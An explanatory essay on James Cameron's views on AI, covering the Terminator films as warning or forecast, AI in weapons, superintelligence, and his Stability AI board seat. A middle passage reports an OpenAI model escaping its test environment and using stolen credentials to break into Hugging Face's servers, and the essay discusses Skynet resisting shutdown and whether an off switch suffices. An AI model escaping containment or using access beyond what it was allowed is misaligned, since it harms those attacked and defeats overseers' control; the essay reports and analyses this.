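# James Cameron on AI: the Terminator warnings and the Stability AI board seat

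## The Terminator and Cameron's claim to have warned the world in 1984

James Cameron, the Canadian director of *Titanic*, the *Avatar* films and the first two *Terminator* films, has spoken about the dangers of artificial intelligence for years. Since September 2024 he has also sat on the board of Stability AI, a company that makes generative AI (software that produces images, video, sound or text after training on many examples). His best-known remark about AI's dangers dates from July 2023, when Vassy Kapelos of CTV News asked him about recent warnings from leading AI researchers. Two months earlier, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists the press calls the godfathers of AI, had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Cameron replied that he shared the researchers' concern, adding, "I warned you guys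 in 1984, and you didn't listen" (CTV News, *'I warned you guys in 1984,' 'Terminator' filmmaker James Cameron says*).

Cameron's claim to have warned the world in 1984 refers to *The Terminator*, his film about a killer robot and the military computer behind it. The line was partly a joke, and My Modern Met's *'Terminator' Director James Cameron Playfully Reminds Us That He Warned Us* noted "a touch of humor" in it. But Cameron used it again in the autumn of 2025 on the Australian programme *7.30*, this time to argue that the science fiction of the eighties was coming true, as Ferguson and Freri report in *James Cameron opens up on AI, future Terminator films*. The claim matters because a real warning would give Cameron forty years of standing on the subject. If the film was only a thriller whose plot needed a computer, his case has to rest on the arguments he makes today, chiefly about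 AI in weapons and about companies racing to build very powerful systems.

### Skynet and Judgment Day

In *The Terminator*, Skynet is an AI defence network that turns against humanity, sets off a nuclear holocaust and leaves machines to hunt the survivors (Bangor University, 2024). By 2029 the human resistance is close to winning, so Skynet sends a Terminator (Arnold Schwarzenegger), a robot with a human exterior, back to Los Angeles in 1984 to kill Sarah Connor before she can give birth to the resistance's leader. The resistance sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her. Skynet never appears on screen, and the film is a chase apart from the few lines of dialogue in which Reese explains what Skynet is.

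In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Schwarzenegger returns as a reprogrammed Terminator that protects Sarah's son John and tells Sarah how the war will begin. *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026), an Associated Press story, retells the Terminator's account. The military removes human decisions from strategic defence, and Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997. It learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet then attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States, and three billion people die. Sarah, John and the Terminator spend the second half of the film trying to prevent the war, and they destroy the research that would have led to Skynet.

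### The film as a warning

Kellman and Bahr doubt that Cameron was sounding an alarm, citing his story that the film came from a fever dream. They contrast him with Kathryn Bigelow, whose nuclear thriller *A House of Dynamite* came out in 2025. Cameron was already telling the dream story when *The Terminator* came out. Cleaver (1984) reported in *James Cameron*, an interview for the science-fiction magazine *Starlog*, that he was "sick and dead broke in Rome", with a fever of 102, finishing *Piranha II*. Cameron later described the dream in BFI's *The Terminator came to me in a dream*. In the dream, which did not involve a computer, he saw a chrome skeleton coming out of a fire. When he woke, he drew it on the hotel's stationery, cut in half at the waist and dragging itself across a tile floor with a kitchen knife.

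In *James Cameron Terminator 2*, an interview with the screenwriting teacher Syd Field, Cameron described a more practical origin for the nuclear war. He reckoned that he could raise three or four million dollars at most, so he needed a story set in a present-day city, with only short, affordable glimpses of the future. He liked robots, and time travel would let him bring one into the present. He also wanted a heroine who has to answer for the future results of actions she knows nothing about, and he asked himself what the most extreme case would be. His answer was a world ruined by nuclear war, with everything depending on a nineteen-year-old waitress. On this account, Skynet seems to have been included because the plot required something to start the war and send the robot.

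The story's origin does not settle what Cameron wanted people to take from it, and the record from 1984 supports his claim. A reporter visited the set that spring, and Cleaver's *Ending The Terminator* (1984) quotes Cameron as saying that "we are very close to creating thinking machines" and that someone could pervert them into a machine like the Terminator. He said the story was meant to entertain, but "I also hope the audience will think about what we ..." He said this before the film's success, so he was not adding the intention in hindsight.

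The warning was still mild. The quotation mentions the danger of a thinking machine in the wrong hands and, more generally, the unplanned side effects of all technology, but not an AI that turns on its own operators. In the same article, Schwarzenegger described the enemy of the future as a "21st Century Government". A month later, Cameron gave *Starlog* a much broader moral, that people's actions have consequences for the future, and said he wanted above all to give the audience a ride.

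When Cameron talked about a specific catastrophe, it was nuclear war. He told the BFI that it had seemed to him "very possible, even likely, given enough time", and that the people around him seemed delusional for ignoring it. In 1991 he said that he had tried to make audiences think about nuclear war by sugar-coating it with an action film, a remark that *Terminator vs. Terminator* (Brians, 1995) quotes from a book on the making of the sequel. *James Cameron Wrote The Greatest Anti-AI Scene In Movie History* (Roberts, 2026) finds a message in *Terminator 2* that Hollywood and Cameron ought to heed now. That is a fair way to watch the film today, but Cameron described his purpose differently at the time.

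Brians, a professor of English who studied nuclear war in fiction, also raises a more serious difficulty with the first film than the dream. A warning should leave people something to do, but in *The Terminator* the war is a fixed fact. No character suggests that anyone could prevent it, and the only way to prepare is to learn to fight afterwards. Brians thought the sequel much better because its heroes set out to stop the war, but he objected to the idea of weapons with a mind of their own, which in his view excused politicians and voters from responsibility. If nobody listened in 1984, that was partly because of the pleasure the first film gave its viewers. Brians had watched it with a young audience that cheered for the Terminator. Cameron was hardly surprised by that sort of reaction, since he told an interviewer in 1985 that "you love to root for the bad guy."

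Cameron was also not the first to tell the story. SFFaudio's *3 Philip K. Dick stories that could have inspired THE TERMINATOR* (2015) describes Dick's "The Great C" (1953), in which survivors of a nuclear war live underground in the shadow of a great computer. It also cites AM, the murderous computer in Harlan Ellison's 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". KQED traces the idea in film from HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), to *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which the United States hands its nuclear arsenal to a computer that joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes charge of the world. Brians thought that Cameron's premise seemed borrowed from *Colossus*. *WarGames* (1983), about a military computer that nearly launches a real attack while playing a game, also showed audiences the danger before *The Terminator* did. It can't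 have been Cameron's source, because Hurd told *Starlog* that she and Cameron had finished their script in May 1982.

Cameron has conceded most of this himself. He told The Ringer in 2021, for an oral history of *Terminator 2*, that earlier films had predicted the rise of AI and that "the Terminator films just jumped on that bandwagon" and turned the prediction into action movies. He said AI was a fantasy in those days. He also said that *Terminator* "isn't about machines" and that its real subject is the human tendency to become like them, much as he had in a 2010 biography quoted by CBR. In 2023, he told CTV News that he had warned everybody. The *Starlog* interview gives that claim some support, but the claim makes a passing hope sound like the point of the film.

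### The film as a forecast

A person can give a sound warning without predicting anything, but Cameron's later remarks treat the film as a forecast that events are confirming. Nobody can judge a forecast right or wrong unless it includes a definite event, a date and some statement of how likely the forecaster thinks the event is.

In the 1984 film, Reese says only that the war is a few years ahead. The sequel set the exact day, 29 August 1997, and Cameron told Hewitt in *James Cameron*, a 2024 interview for the magazine *Empire*, that he had made it up "out of whole cloth". He was writing in 1990 and thought that seven years would be enough. To make the day seem ordinary, he also invented a trivial headline for it, Michael Jackson's fortieth birthday. A couple of years later he discovered that 29 August really was Jackson's birthday, though Jackson turned thirty-nine in 1997. A detail in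 the films can therefore come almost exactly true without any foresight, which matters when people match scenes from them to the news.

Cameron did not say how likely his scenario was, and the films do not fit the idea of a prediction. The script includes the line "the future is not set", and the heroes of the sequel try to prevent the war. Individual elements of the story can still be compared with the world of late 2026.

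The film's central warning is about AI controlling nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state is known to have given an AI system the power to launch them. However, Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?* cites James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb*, which argues that the world is on course to build AI into nuclear weapons systems. Armed forces also use AI to suggest targets for conventional strikes. They generally say they keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the machine's decision before it takes effect.

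Nobody has shown that any AI system is self-aware, and researchers have no agreed test for it. The other claim in that scene, that Skynet learns "at a geometric rate", is closer to reality. AI has improved very quickly, though mostly because companies keep training new models, whereas Skynet teaches itself in the weeks after the military switches it on. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. Skynet is well beyond AGI, since it plans a world war and invents a time machine. Cameron said on *7.30* that an artificial superintelligence had been science fiction when he made the film.

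People who nicknamed 22 July 2026 "Skynet Day" had Skynet's hostility to humans in mind. An OpenAI model had escaped from a closed test environment onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Kellman and Bahr report that many researchers took the break-out as proof of what they had been saying for years, and that the head of a safety-testing team at Anthropic, a rival developer, called it "the first true AI safety incident". The model resembled Skynet in doing something its makers had not foreseen and getting past their barriers. In the Associated Press account, though, the model does not see people as a threat or try to hurt anyone, and Kellman and Bahr say that the Skynet of the films is not at hand. They also compare the episode to the velociraptors of *Jurassic Park* working out how to open a door. Such a loose likeness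 fits almost any story about a creation that escapes, so it is no reason to give Cameron special credit for foresight.

The films were half right about who would build the machine. In *Terminator 2*, a private contractor, Cyberdyne Systems, develops the technology, and the American military buys it and puts it in charge. Companies do sell AI to armed forces, and the Defense Department is rapidly expanding its use. But the most capable systems of 2026 came from firms that sell to the general public, and the model that broke into Hugging Face belonged to one of those firms. Cameron now expects a company to build AGI first.

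August 1997 passed without the predicted war, and Cameron told Hewitt he thought the day had come and gone without his noticing. The remaining date is 2029, the year the Terminators travel back from. "We can still hit that one," he said, but he was talking about the thousands of American and Russian warheads and about human stupidity. He added that maybe AI could come along and help.

### A script that keeps going out of date

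Cameron has been working on another Terminator story since at least 2023. That May he told the audience at Dell Technologies World, a trade conference, that he had started writing and then stopped to see where AI was going, as Moreno (2023) reported in *James Cameron has paused writing a new Terminator due to AI development*. By 2024, he told Hewitt, he planned to drop everything specific to the old films and keep a few principles: powerless people fighting for their lives, authorities who don't help them, and AI. In September 2025 he admitted to CNN that he had not got very far, as Cassidy (2025) reported in *TERMINATOR Director James Cameron Confirms He's Working On New Movie*. In October 2026, *Krieg der Zeiten*, a report in the German newspaper Express, still described a new film only as in the works.

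Cameron said on *7.30* that the technology was moving so fast that he was struggling to find a story that "won't be obsolete in a year". In 1990, he had set Judgment Day seven years in the future and thought that was plenty of time.

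## What Cameron warns of: AI in weapons and superintelligence

Cameron makes two arguments about AI, often in the same interview. The first is about the weaponization of AI, which means giving AI systems a role in choosing targets, using force or running military operations. This danger comes from speed and rivalry, and does not require an AI that is hostile to people or smarter than they are. The second is about AGI and superintelligence, and the companies that would own such systems. A reader can accept one argument without the other, though Cameron rarely separates them.

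### Warnings before 2023

Both arguments go back at least to September 2017, when Cameron and the director Tim Miller were preparing the film that became *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019). Skydance's *James Cameron Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reprints their joint interview with The Hollywood Reporter. In it, Cameron cited Vladimir Putin's recent remark that the nation that perfects AI will dominate the world. He expected every other country to reason that it would never have built military AI, but now had to do so before its rivals did. He also asked who had the money to build a machine smarter than a human, and said that a business would teach it greed and a defence department would teach it to kill.

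Miller did not expect AI to want people dead. He thought such a goal would be beneath it because it would lack the urges that evolution left in humans, and he chose to believe it would be better than us. Cameron answered that AI would at the very least reflect the best and worst of human nature, because people make and program it. Cameron repeated this idea in Washington seven years later.

Seibold's *Director James Cameron Believes The Events In The Terminator Could Happen* reports that Cameron said on the podcast *SmartLess*, in an episode dated 19 December 2022, that AI could be great but could also "literally be the end of the world". His reason was that "no technology has ever not been weaponized". That claim is too sweeping to be literally true, but he hardly needs it, since armed forces already use AI. He admitted that AI scientists start laughing whenever he puts his hand up at one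 of their seminars. He also speculated that an AI might already have taken over the world and be hiding this by controlling the media. No evidence could count against that idea, and it doesn't strengthen his case.

### The weapons argument

Cameron made most of his argument about AI in weapons in a July 2023 interview with CTV News. When the interviewer, Kapelos, asked about the risk of human extinction, he talked about an arms race. Mediaite's *James Cameron Believes AI Can Spark a ‘Nuclear Arms Race’* gives a fuller transcription, in which he tells her to follow the money. He said that a company that builds AI to dominate a market teaches it greed, and people who build it for defence teach it paranoia.

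In 2017 he had said that a defence department would teach AI to kill. "Paranoia" suits his argument better, because a system built to look for attacks may see one that isn't there. Both words are loose, though. An AI learns from the task its developers train it for and the examples they give it, and does not pick up motives simply because its owner has them.

Cameron argues that each side will build military AI because it assumes its rival will, and that this competition will escalate like the nuclear arms race. Once both sides have the technology, he told Kapelos, computers could fight a whole battle too fast for people to step in and de-escalate.

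This version leaves open the possibility that two armies could both own fast AI and still insist that people make the decisions. Cameron took up this possibility in October 2024, in a video address to a robotics summit in Washington. The host was the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a group that wants the United States to lead in AI. The summit was meant to chart a national strategy for leadership in robotics, so he was speaking to people working on the race he feared.

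*The Father of the Terminator Speaks Out* (Poole, 2024) summarises the address. Cameron started with the drones in Ukraine, where a soldier at a distance still decided whether to fire, and asked what would happen once a machine had "kill authority". In a human army, the whole chain of command shares the moral burden of killing, and the soldier who pulls the trigger can point to orders. It is unclear who would carry that burden for a robot. Armies also have a military reason to prefer robots, which don't hesitate, feel fear or suffer from post-traumatic stress. A country that keeps people in charge on principle could therefore start losing to one that doesn't, and might drop the principle.

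Cameron expected the same logic to apply to AGI. According to SCSP's (2026) caption to a clip of the address, he estimated that a country would attach AGI to a weapon about ten minutes after an adversary had done so.

He extended the argument to nuclear war in August 2025, while promoting *Ghosts of Hiroshima*, a Charles Pellegrino book he plans to film. He told Rolling Stone that he still saw a danger of a "Terminator-style apocalypse" if people combined AI with weapons systems, including nuclear ones. He said events would move so fast that only a superintelligence could process them, and "maybe we'll be smart and keep a human in the loop". The Daily Beast's *James Cameron Says AI May Cause ‘Terminator-Style’ Nuclear Apocalypse* also quotes him adding that humans are fallible too and that their mistakes have already brought the world close to nuclear war, before ending with "I don't know."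 Two months later, on *7.30*, he told Ferguson and Freri that an arms race in which people connect AI to nuclear command and control, the system leaders use to order a nuclear strike, was no longer science fiction.

Cameron's concession about human error weakens the case for human judgment as a safeguard, but it doesn't justify removing it. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer's warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. People have caused some close calls and stopped others. Stopping one takes time to question what the machine reports, and Cameron argues that AI will take that time away.

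### AI in recent wars and in nuclear forces

Israel's recent wars offer the best-documented case of AI helping to choose targets. Kellman and Bahr describe Gospel, a tool Israel launched in early 2021 that sorts through digitised intelligence and suggests strike targets. Another tool, Lavender, filters intelligence databases to narrow lists of potential targets, including people. An intelligence officer who used the systems told the Associated Press that Lavender ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says its analysts, working with high-ranking officers, independently examine the suggested targets and weigh the military advantage against the collateral damage.

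By the military's account, a human is in the loop. Whether that person does more than approve the software's choices depends on how many names it produces and how long an officer has to review each one. An officer who sees a high score before the evidence also has a reason to agree from the start. Lavender shows that Cameron's worry about people merely approving a machine's choices is realistic. It gives little support to his claim about speed, because no enemy AI was forcing Israeli officers to hurry.

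The war in Ukraine comes closer to what he described, since both sides use drones in large numbers and keep adapting to each other. Scientific American's *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence* cites reports of fully autonomous drones there. If those reports are accurate, some machines already have the authority to kill that Cameron presented as the next step. But a drone that selects and hits a target on its own is still far from an AI that runs a whole battle.

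In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American armed forces, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum", meaning that machines might be able to make life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on the rules. Ten years later, Kellman and Bahr wrote that people still could not agree on which guardrails AI agents needed, or whether they needed any.

Nuclear-war researchers who met at the University of Chicago in July 2025 agreed that AI would inevitably become part of nuclear weapons systems but differed over the dangers, The Daily Beast reports, citing Wired. The risks depend largely on what AI does in those systems, which need not include deciding to launch. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That pledge covers only the final decision. If AI interprets the radar and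 satellite data, a president could personally order a launch while still relying on AI to detect whether an attack is under way.

The weakest part of Cameron's argument is the move from fast combat to nuclear war. A drone may have to react within a second, but a country with missiles on hidden submarines can absorb a first strike and answer hours later, so it gains little by letting a computer decide. But the United States and Russia also keep land-based missiles that they can launch on warning, before enemy warheads arrive, and a leader who wants to do so has only minutes. That time pressure exists without AI, but it gives governments a motive to rely on AI.

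Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates raised a broader objection in July 2023, a few days before Cameron spoke to CTV. Fortune (2023) quotes his view that the nuclear nonproliferation regime, whatever its faults, "has prevented the all-out nuclear war" that his generation feared. Hinton made a similar point that September in CNN's *Artificial Intelligence, Its Promise and Peril* (2023), a programme on which Cameron also appeared. He said that the United States and Russia had cooperated during the Cold War because nuclear war was clearly bad for both. If rivals could restrain themselves then, a country that expects its rivals to build a technology does not necessarily have to build it too.

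This is a good objection to the idea that an AI arms race is inevitable, but Hinton was talking about AI that might wipe out everyone. Governments have a common interest in preventing that, but much less interest in giving up a weapon that helps them beat an enemy. Military AI is also harder to police than nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but the only difference between a drone that waits for a human order and one that doesn't may be its software. Hinton told CNN that replacing soldiers with robots would make it politically much easier to start wars. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues also argue, in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapon Systems Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, that such weapons could make relations between states less stable. Gates has since become more worried about AI in general. GeekWire's list of press coverage includes a Wall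 Street Journal article on his 5,784-word warning, with the words "There is no plan" in its headline.

Cameron is right that armies have strong reasons to adopt AI and to leave fewer decisions to people. But he hasn't shown that they can't agree on limits, least of all for nuclear weapons, where they have the least reason to rush and the strongest shared interest in caution.

### The superintelligence argument

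In the same CNN programme, Cameron told Fareed Zakaria that a superintelligent AGI would not want a nuclear war, because the electromagnetic pulse from the explosions would destroy too much of its own electronics. He thought it would do "exactly what's happening right now" and get people addicted to their devices. He said the public was giving control to a "techno dictatorship", which a supercomputer could easily run for its own ends. He also saw a new arms race, in which whoever reached superintelligence first would dominate the world.

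This scenario and the nuclear apocalypse he described to Rolling Stone two years later have different causes, though they seem to contradict each other. On CNN, he described a superintelligence that achieves its goals without a war. In the Rolling Stone interview, armed forces hurriedly bring AI into their nuclear systems and lose control of a crisis.

Cameron sounded less impressed by AI when he spoke to an audience in Ottawa on the day of his CTV interview. He said that anyone worried about AI being better than people should remember how much hardware a chatbot needs. CTV News' *James Cameron on deep sea exploration, artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying that it takes an acre of processors and 10 to 20 megawatts, while "we're doing it with three pounds of meat". His point about efficiency is fair, but high power use doesn't protect people from AI built by a company willing to pay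 for the electricity.

Cameron raised a milder worry with Bill Gates in September 2024, in the first episode of the Netflix series *What's Next? The Future with Bill Gates*. LADbible reports that Cameron said he put his faith in AI for medicine, but asked what would replace people's sense of purpose "as we take people out of the loop", by which he meant losing useful work rather than losing control over weapons. He also told Gates that science fiction was getting hard to write, according to Business Insider.

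Cameron developed the argument most fully in the SCSP address a month later. He said that AGI would probably come from one of the big technology companies rather than from a government, which at least in theory answers to the public. A company's AGI would serve the company's goals. The company would also hold an enormous amount of personal data and would have tools for persuading the people it had studied. Calfkicker's *James Cameron says Artificial Intelligence will be a lot worse than Terminator* quotes his warning that surveillance capitalism, the business of making money from data about people's behaviour, could quickly turn into "digital totalitarianism". The companies would become "self-appointed arbiters of human good", which he compared to a fox guarding a henhouse.

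He called this a scarier scenario than *The Terminator*, "if for no other reason than it's no longer science fiction." Poole's summary adds another reason: Skynet's intentions were at least clear, while a company's AGI could arrive disguised as convenience and change society before anyone had voted on it. Cameron's comparison mixes fact and forecast, since companies were certainly collecting personal data on a vast scale in 2024, but he was predicting the AGI that would exploit it.

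Cameron then said in the address that AGI would be as good or as evil as people are. He did not think that rules would solve the problem. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics forbid robots to harm humans, but societies make exceptions to such rules every day in the name of justice, war or security.

Cameron returned to the point in December 2025 on a podcast with Michael Biehn, who played Kyle Reese in *The Terminator*. Researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. According to Fox News, Cameron described it as keeping a superintelligence in line with human good, and he saw a fundamental problem with this because people can't agree on anything about what is best for human beings.

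On *7.30*, Cameron said that society was failing to put the brakes on superintelligence while "a bunch of rich people trying to get richer" raced to be first. GamesRadar's *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"* reports that he named three existential threats in the Rolling Stone interview: superintelligence, nuclear weapons, and the damage people are doing to the climate and the natural world. He added that superintelligence might turn out to be "the answer".

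### Whether a company's AGI could escape control

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, answered such fears on the same CNN programme by saying, "You can always unplug them." He expected a few very large systems, with security services watching them and a guard ready to switch each one off on the president's orders. He was also convinced that governments would regulate the leading developers, because their models were too powerful and too visible to escape attention. If he was right, no company would be able to use its AGI solely for its own ends.

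An off switch is a good answer to an AI that disobeys its owner, provided that people notice in time. The OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face showed that a model can do damage elsewhere before they do. But Cameron's "digital totalitarianism" could also come from an AGI that does exactly what its owner wants, and that owner would have no reason to turn it off. Only a government could then step in, and it would have to act before the company that owned the AGI became too powerful to restrain. Kellman and Bahr found that governments offered little protection in 2026, with countries writing their own laws, some of which conflict.

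Cameron's point about morality is less persuasive. People disagree about religion and politics, but nearly all would agree that AI should not exterminate or enslave them. Developers could try to build in that minimum without settling anything else. Hinton told CNN that the best idea anyone had was to give these systems strong ethical principles from the beginning, though he said only that "maybe" this could be done. The harder problem may be getting an AI to follow any principle reliably. In the 2017 interview, Miller gave the example of a program that is told to destroy cancer, a goal everyone supports, and wipes out humanity because people are a source of cancer.

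Cameron's best reply is his point about Asimov's laws, that people agree killing is wrong until they want an exception, and armies routinely want exceptions. Hinton saw the same difficulty, and told CNN that it would be hard to build in ethical principles because defence departments want robots that will kill people.

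## The Stability AI board seat and his case for generative AI

Cameron joined the board of Stability AI a month before he warned the Washington robotics summit about companies that own AGI. The AI company became known for Stable Diffusion, a family of models that turn a written description into a picture. To train such a model, developers add random noise to captioned pictures until nothing recognisable is left, and the model learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's description. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and let anyone download it.

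### The rescue of Stability AI

Stability AI struggled to make money from a product it gave away, and ABC News' *AI image-generator startup Stability AI looks for reshoot with new CEO* also lists lawsuits and misuse among its troubles. Its co-founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, quit in March 2024. The Decoder's *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding*, citing The Information, reports that the company lost more than $30 million on revenue of less than $5 million in the first quarter of that year. It also owed nearly $100 million to cloud providers. Investors had once valued it at $1 billion, according to Palazzolo and Mascarenhas.

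In June, Stability AI (2024) announced new investors and management. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, became executive chairman, and Prem Akkaraju became chief executive. The investors included Eric Schmidt, who had told CNN that people could always unplug a dangerous AI. Complete Music Update's *Stability AI raises new finance, appoints Sean Parker as Chair* (2024) puts the new investment at a reported $80 million.

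Akkaraju had been chief executive of Weta Digital, a visual effects (VFX) company that worked on the *Avatar* films. *Stability AI's new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing* (Hays, 2024) reports that Parker had worked with him there, and that Akkaraju phoned Cameron during the rescue to check that Stability AI "was worth looking at." That December Akkaraju said the company had no debt and was growing by triple digits, but he would not disclose its revenue, which could still be small after doubling from less than $5 million a quarter.

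### The appointment and the investment

Stability AI (2024) announced Cameron's appointment to its board on 24 September. He joined Parker, Akkaraju, Dana Settle of the venture capital firm Greycroft and Colin Bryant of the investment firm Coatue on the board. In his statement, Cameron said he had been at the forefront of computer-generated imagery for more than thirty years. He called the intersection of that technology with generative AI "the next wave" and described the two as "two totally different engines of creation".

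Ordinary computer imagery and generative AI differ mostly in how much control the artist has. In ordinary computer imagery, artists build a digital object and decide how it moves and is lit, and the computer calculates the picture from that. An artist who wants a character's hand lower can move the hand. A generative model produces a finished picture directly, which is much faster but gives the artist less control over the details. Effects studios want that speed without losing control.

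By August 2026 Cameron had also invested in the company. Stability AI (2026) announced a $76 million funding round, which brought the total under Akkaraju to $232 million, and named Cameron as a board member and individual investor. He was not among the investors the company listed in June 2024, and the new announcement does not give the size of his stake. The new investors included the games publisher Electronic Arts and the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner. Dina (2026), in *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model*, notes that Stability AI disclosed no valuation and had narrowed its business to tools for professionals in music, games and entertainment. As an investor, Cameron stands to gain if film studios adopt the kind of software he recommends.

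### What he wanted to learn

Cameron explained his decision in April 2025 on *Boz to the Future*, a podcast hosted by Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. *Boz to the Future Episode 23* mentions that Cameron's 3D company, Lightstorm Vision, had recently signed a deal with Meta to make entertainment for its headsets.

Cameron told Bosworth that in the old days he would have founded a company to work the technology out, but he had learned that this was perhaps not the best way. Gizmodo's *James Cameron Hopes Future Filmmakers Will Use AI to Save Jobs* reports that he instead wanted to learn what the developers were aiming for, how long their development cycle was, and what resources it took to build a model for one particular purpose. He then wanted to fit such a model into the visual effects process. Popverse's *Avatar creator James Cameron is cautiously pro-generative AI* also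 quotes him as saying that his goal was "not necessarily" to make a pile of money.

This account is believable, because a board member sees a company's plans and budgets and can press it to build the tools his own films need. Cameron didn't need to own part of the company to do either, though, so his investment suggests he also expects it to do well.

### Halving the cost of a film

Cameron's case for the technology is mainly about money. If people want to keep seeing films like *Dune* or his own, he told Bosworth, "we've got to figure out how to cut the cost of that in half". TheWrap's *James Cameron Reveals What Makes Him Hopeful Yet 'Queasy' About AI* puts the reported budget of *Avatar: The Way of Water* (2022) at $460 million and says that Hollywood has watched its costs more closely since the pandemic and the strikes. Cameron said he meant doubling the speed at which artists finish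 a shot, so that they can "move on and do other cool things", not laying off half the staff of an effects company.

An example with invented numbers shows what this would take. Suppose a studio makes one film a year for $200 million. Half pays 1,000 effects artists $100,000 each, and the other half pays for everything else, such as the cast, sets and computers. New tools then double the artists' speed, so a film needs only 500 artists for a year.

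| Invented example | Films a year | Artists employed | Artists' wages per film | Total cost per film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new tools | 1 | 1,000 | $100 million | $200 million |
| Double speed, staff and output unchanged | 1 | 1,000 | $100 million | $200 million |
| Double speed, half the staff | 1 | 500 | $50 million | $150 million |
| Double speed, twice the output | 2 | 1,000 | $50 million | $150 million |

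If the studio keeps everyone and still makes one film a year, it saves nothing, because it is paying people who have no work for half the year. Even when it saves money, the film costs a quarter less rather than half, since faster artists don't make the cast cheaper. To halve the cost of this film, the artists would have to work for nothing. Faster artists alone therefore can't meet Cameron's target unless their work makes up nearly the whole budget.

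The studio can keep all 1,000 artists only if it makes two films a year, which would raise its annual spending from $200 million to $300 million. If its spending stays the same, it can make four films every three years with about 667 artists, and a third of the staff will lose their jobs.

The main difficulty with his answer about jobs is that studios want cheaper effects so they can spend less, but his plan protects artists only if studios spend more. Artists can't move on to other cool things unless someone pays for them, and audiences will see only so many spectacular films a year.

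Cameron's better reply is that expensive films may disappear. If the hypothetical studio could no longer afford a $200 million film every year and made one every two years instead, it would have work for only 500 artists even without AI. Faster tools that let it keep making one a year would then eliminate no jobs, and any extra film would add some. Whether AI saves or destroys jobs depends on how many films studios would have made without it, which nobody can know in advance. Cameron also described the doubling in speed as a goal and did not report achieving it.

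### Actors, scripts and the *Avatar* films

Cameron is much less welcoming of generative AI when it replaces actors. In November 2025, promoting *Avatar: Fire and Ash*, he told CBS that it could make up a character, an actor and a whole performance from a text prompt, and that this was "horrifying to me". TheWrap's *James Cameron Says Using Generative AI to Create Characters Is 'Horrifying'* reports that he called it the opposite of performance capture, the method used in the *Avatar* films, which records an actor's movement and face to drive a computer-made character. He said people had suspected for years that he was using computers to replace actors, but that performance capture celebrates the work of actor and director together.

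In an interview quoted by The A.V. Club's *Sorry, Tilly Norwood, James Cameron says that there's no generative AI*, Cameron said of generative AI, "We don't use it on the Avatar films." He expected Hollywood to police itself on replacing actors. According to Popverse, he had already announced that *Fire and Ash* would open with a title card stating that the film was made without generative AI.

Cameron does allow other kinds of AI. In VFX Voice's *The Burning Ambition of Avatar* (2026), he says that turning an actor's face into a character's involves some machine learning. Animators still do much of the work by hand, down to the pressure of a character's fingers. He also says that generative AI has arrived "with all of its threat and promise" and that he will probably rethink the tools before *Avatar 4* and *5*. The crew shot *Fire and Ash* together with *The Way of Water*, which came out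 only months after Stable Diffusion, so timing as well as principle may help explain why the third film has no generative AI.

Cameron's wish to protect actors also doesn't justify the whole ban. It gives no reason to keep generative AI out of a volcanic landscape with nobody in it. Animators, like actors, decide how a character grips a rope or tenses a neck, and protecting actors doesn't settle how much of an animator's work software can take over before it replaces the animator.

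Meanwhile, his own business is buying AI for work that doesn't interfere with performers. In September 2026, Lightstorm Vision acquired Outsyders, a company with AI-driven tools for 3D post-production. *James Cameron's Lightstorm Acquires AI-Driven 3D Tech Company Outsyders* (Chitwood, 2026) reports that Cameron had worked with the company on his concert film with Billie Eilish.

He had ruled out AI screenwriting in 2023. Gizmodo quotes his view that a "disembodied mind" which regurgitates what people have said about love, fear and mortality would produce a "word salad" and never move an audience. He added that he knew of nobody who was even thinking of having AI write a screenplay, although Hollywood's writers went on strike that year partly to stop studios from doing so. This argument is weaker than his argument about actors, because audiences respond to the words they hear, usually without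 knowing who wrote them, and a model might write a moving scene about grief without having felt any.

### Copyright and the company's lawsuits

In a passage VideoNuze quotes, Cameron told Bosworth that people in Hollywood who worry about training data are "looking at it all wrong". He argued that every artist is a model trained on whatever they have seen, and said he makes films with instructions in his head such as "in the style of Ridley Scott". Nobody can tell him what to watch, he said, but he would be sued if he copied *Star Wars*, so he makes each script different enough from its sources to be his own. He concluded that the law should judge a model's output, not its training data.

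Discussing scripts in 2023, Cameron said that AI only regurgitated other people's work, which made it unlike a writer. That is hard to reconcile with his 2025 claim that artists and AI are both models working from their influences. He could answer that a writer also draws on his own life, but then a writer is more than a model, and the comparison does less to excuse the training.

There is also a legal difference. Copyright law restricts copying, and developers copy pictures to train AI on them, whereas a director who watches *Star Wars* in a cinema makes no copy. AI pictures in the style of the animator Hayao Miyazaki made Cameron "a little bit queasy", and he thinks people should discourage such imitations. But his rule of judging the output would usually allow them, because copyright protects particular works, not styles.

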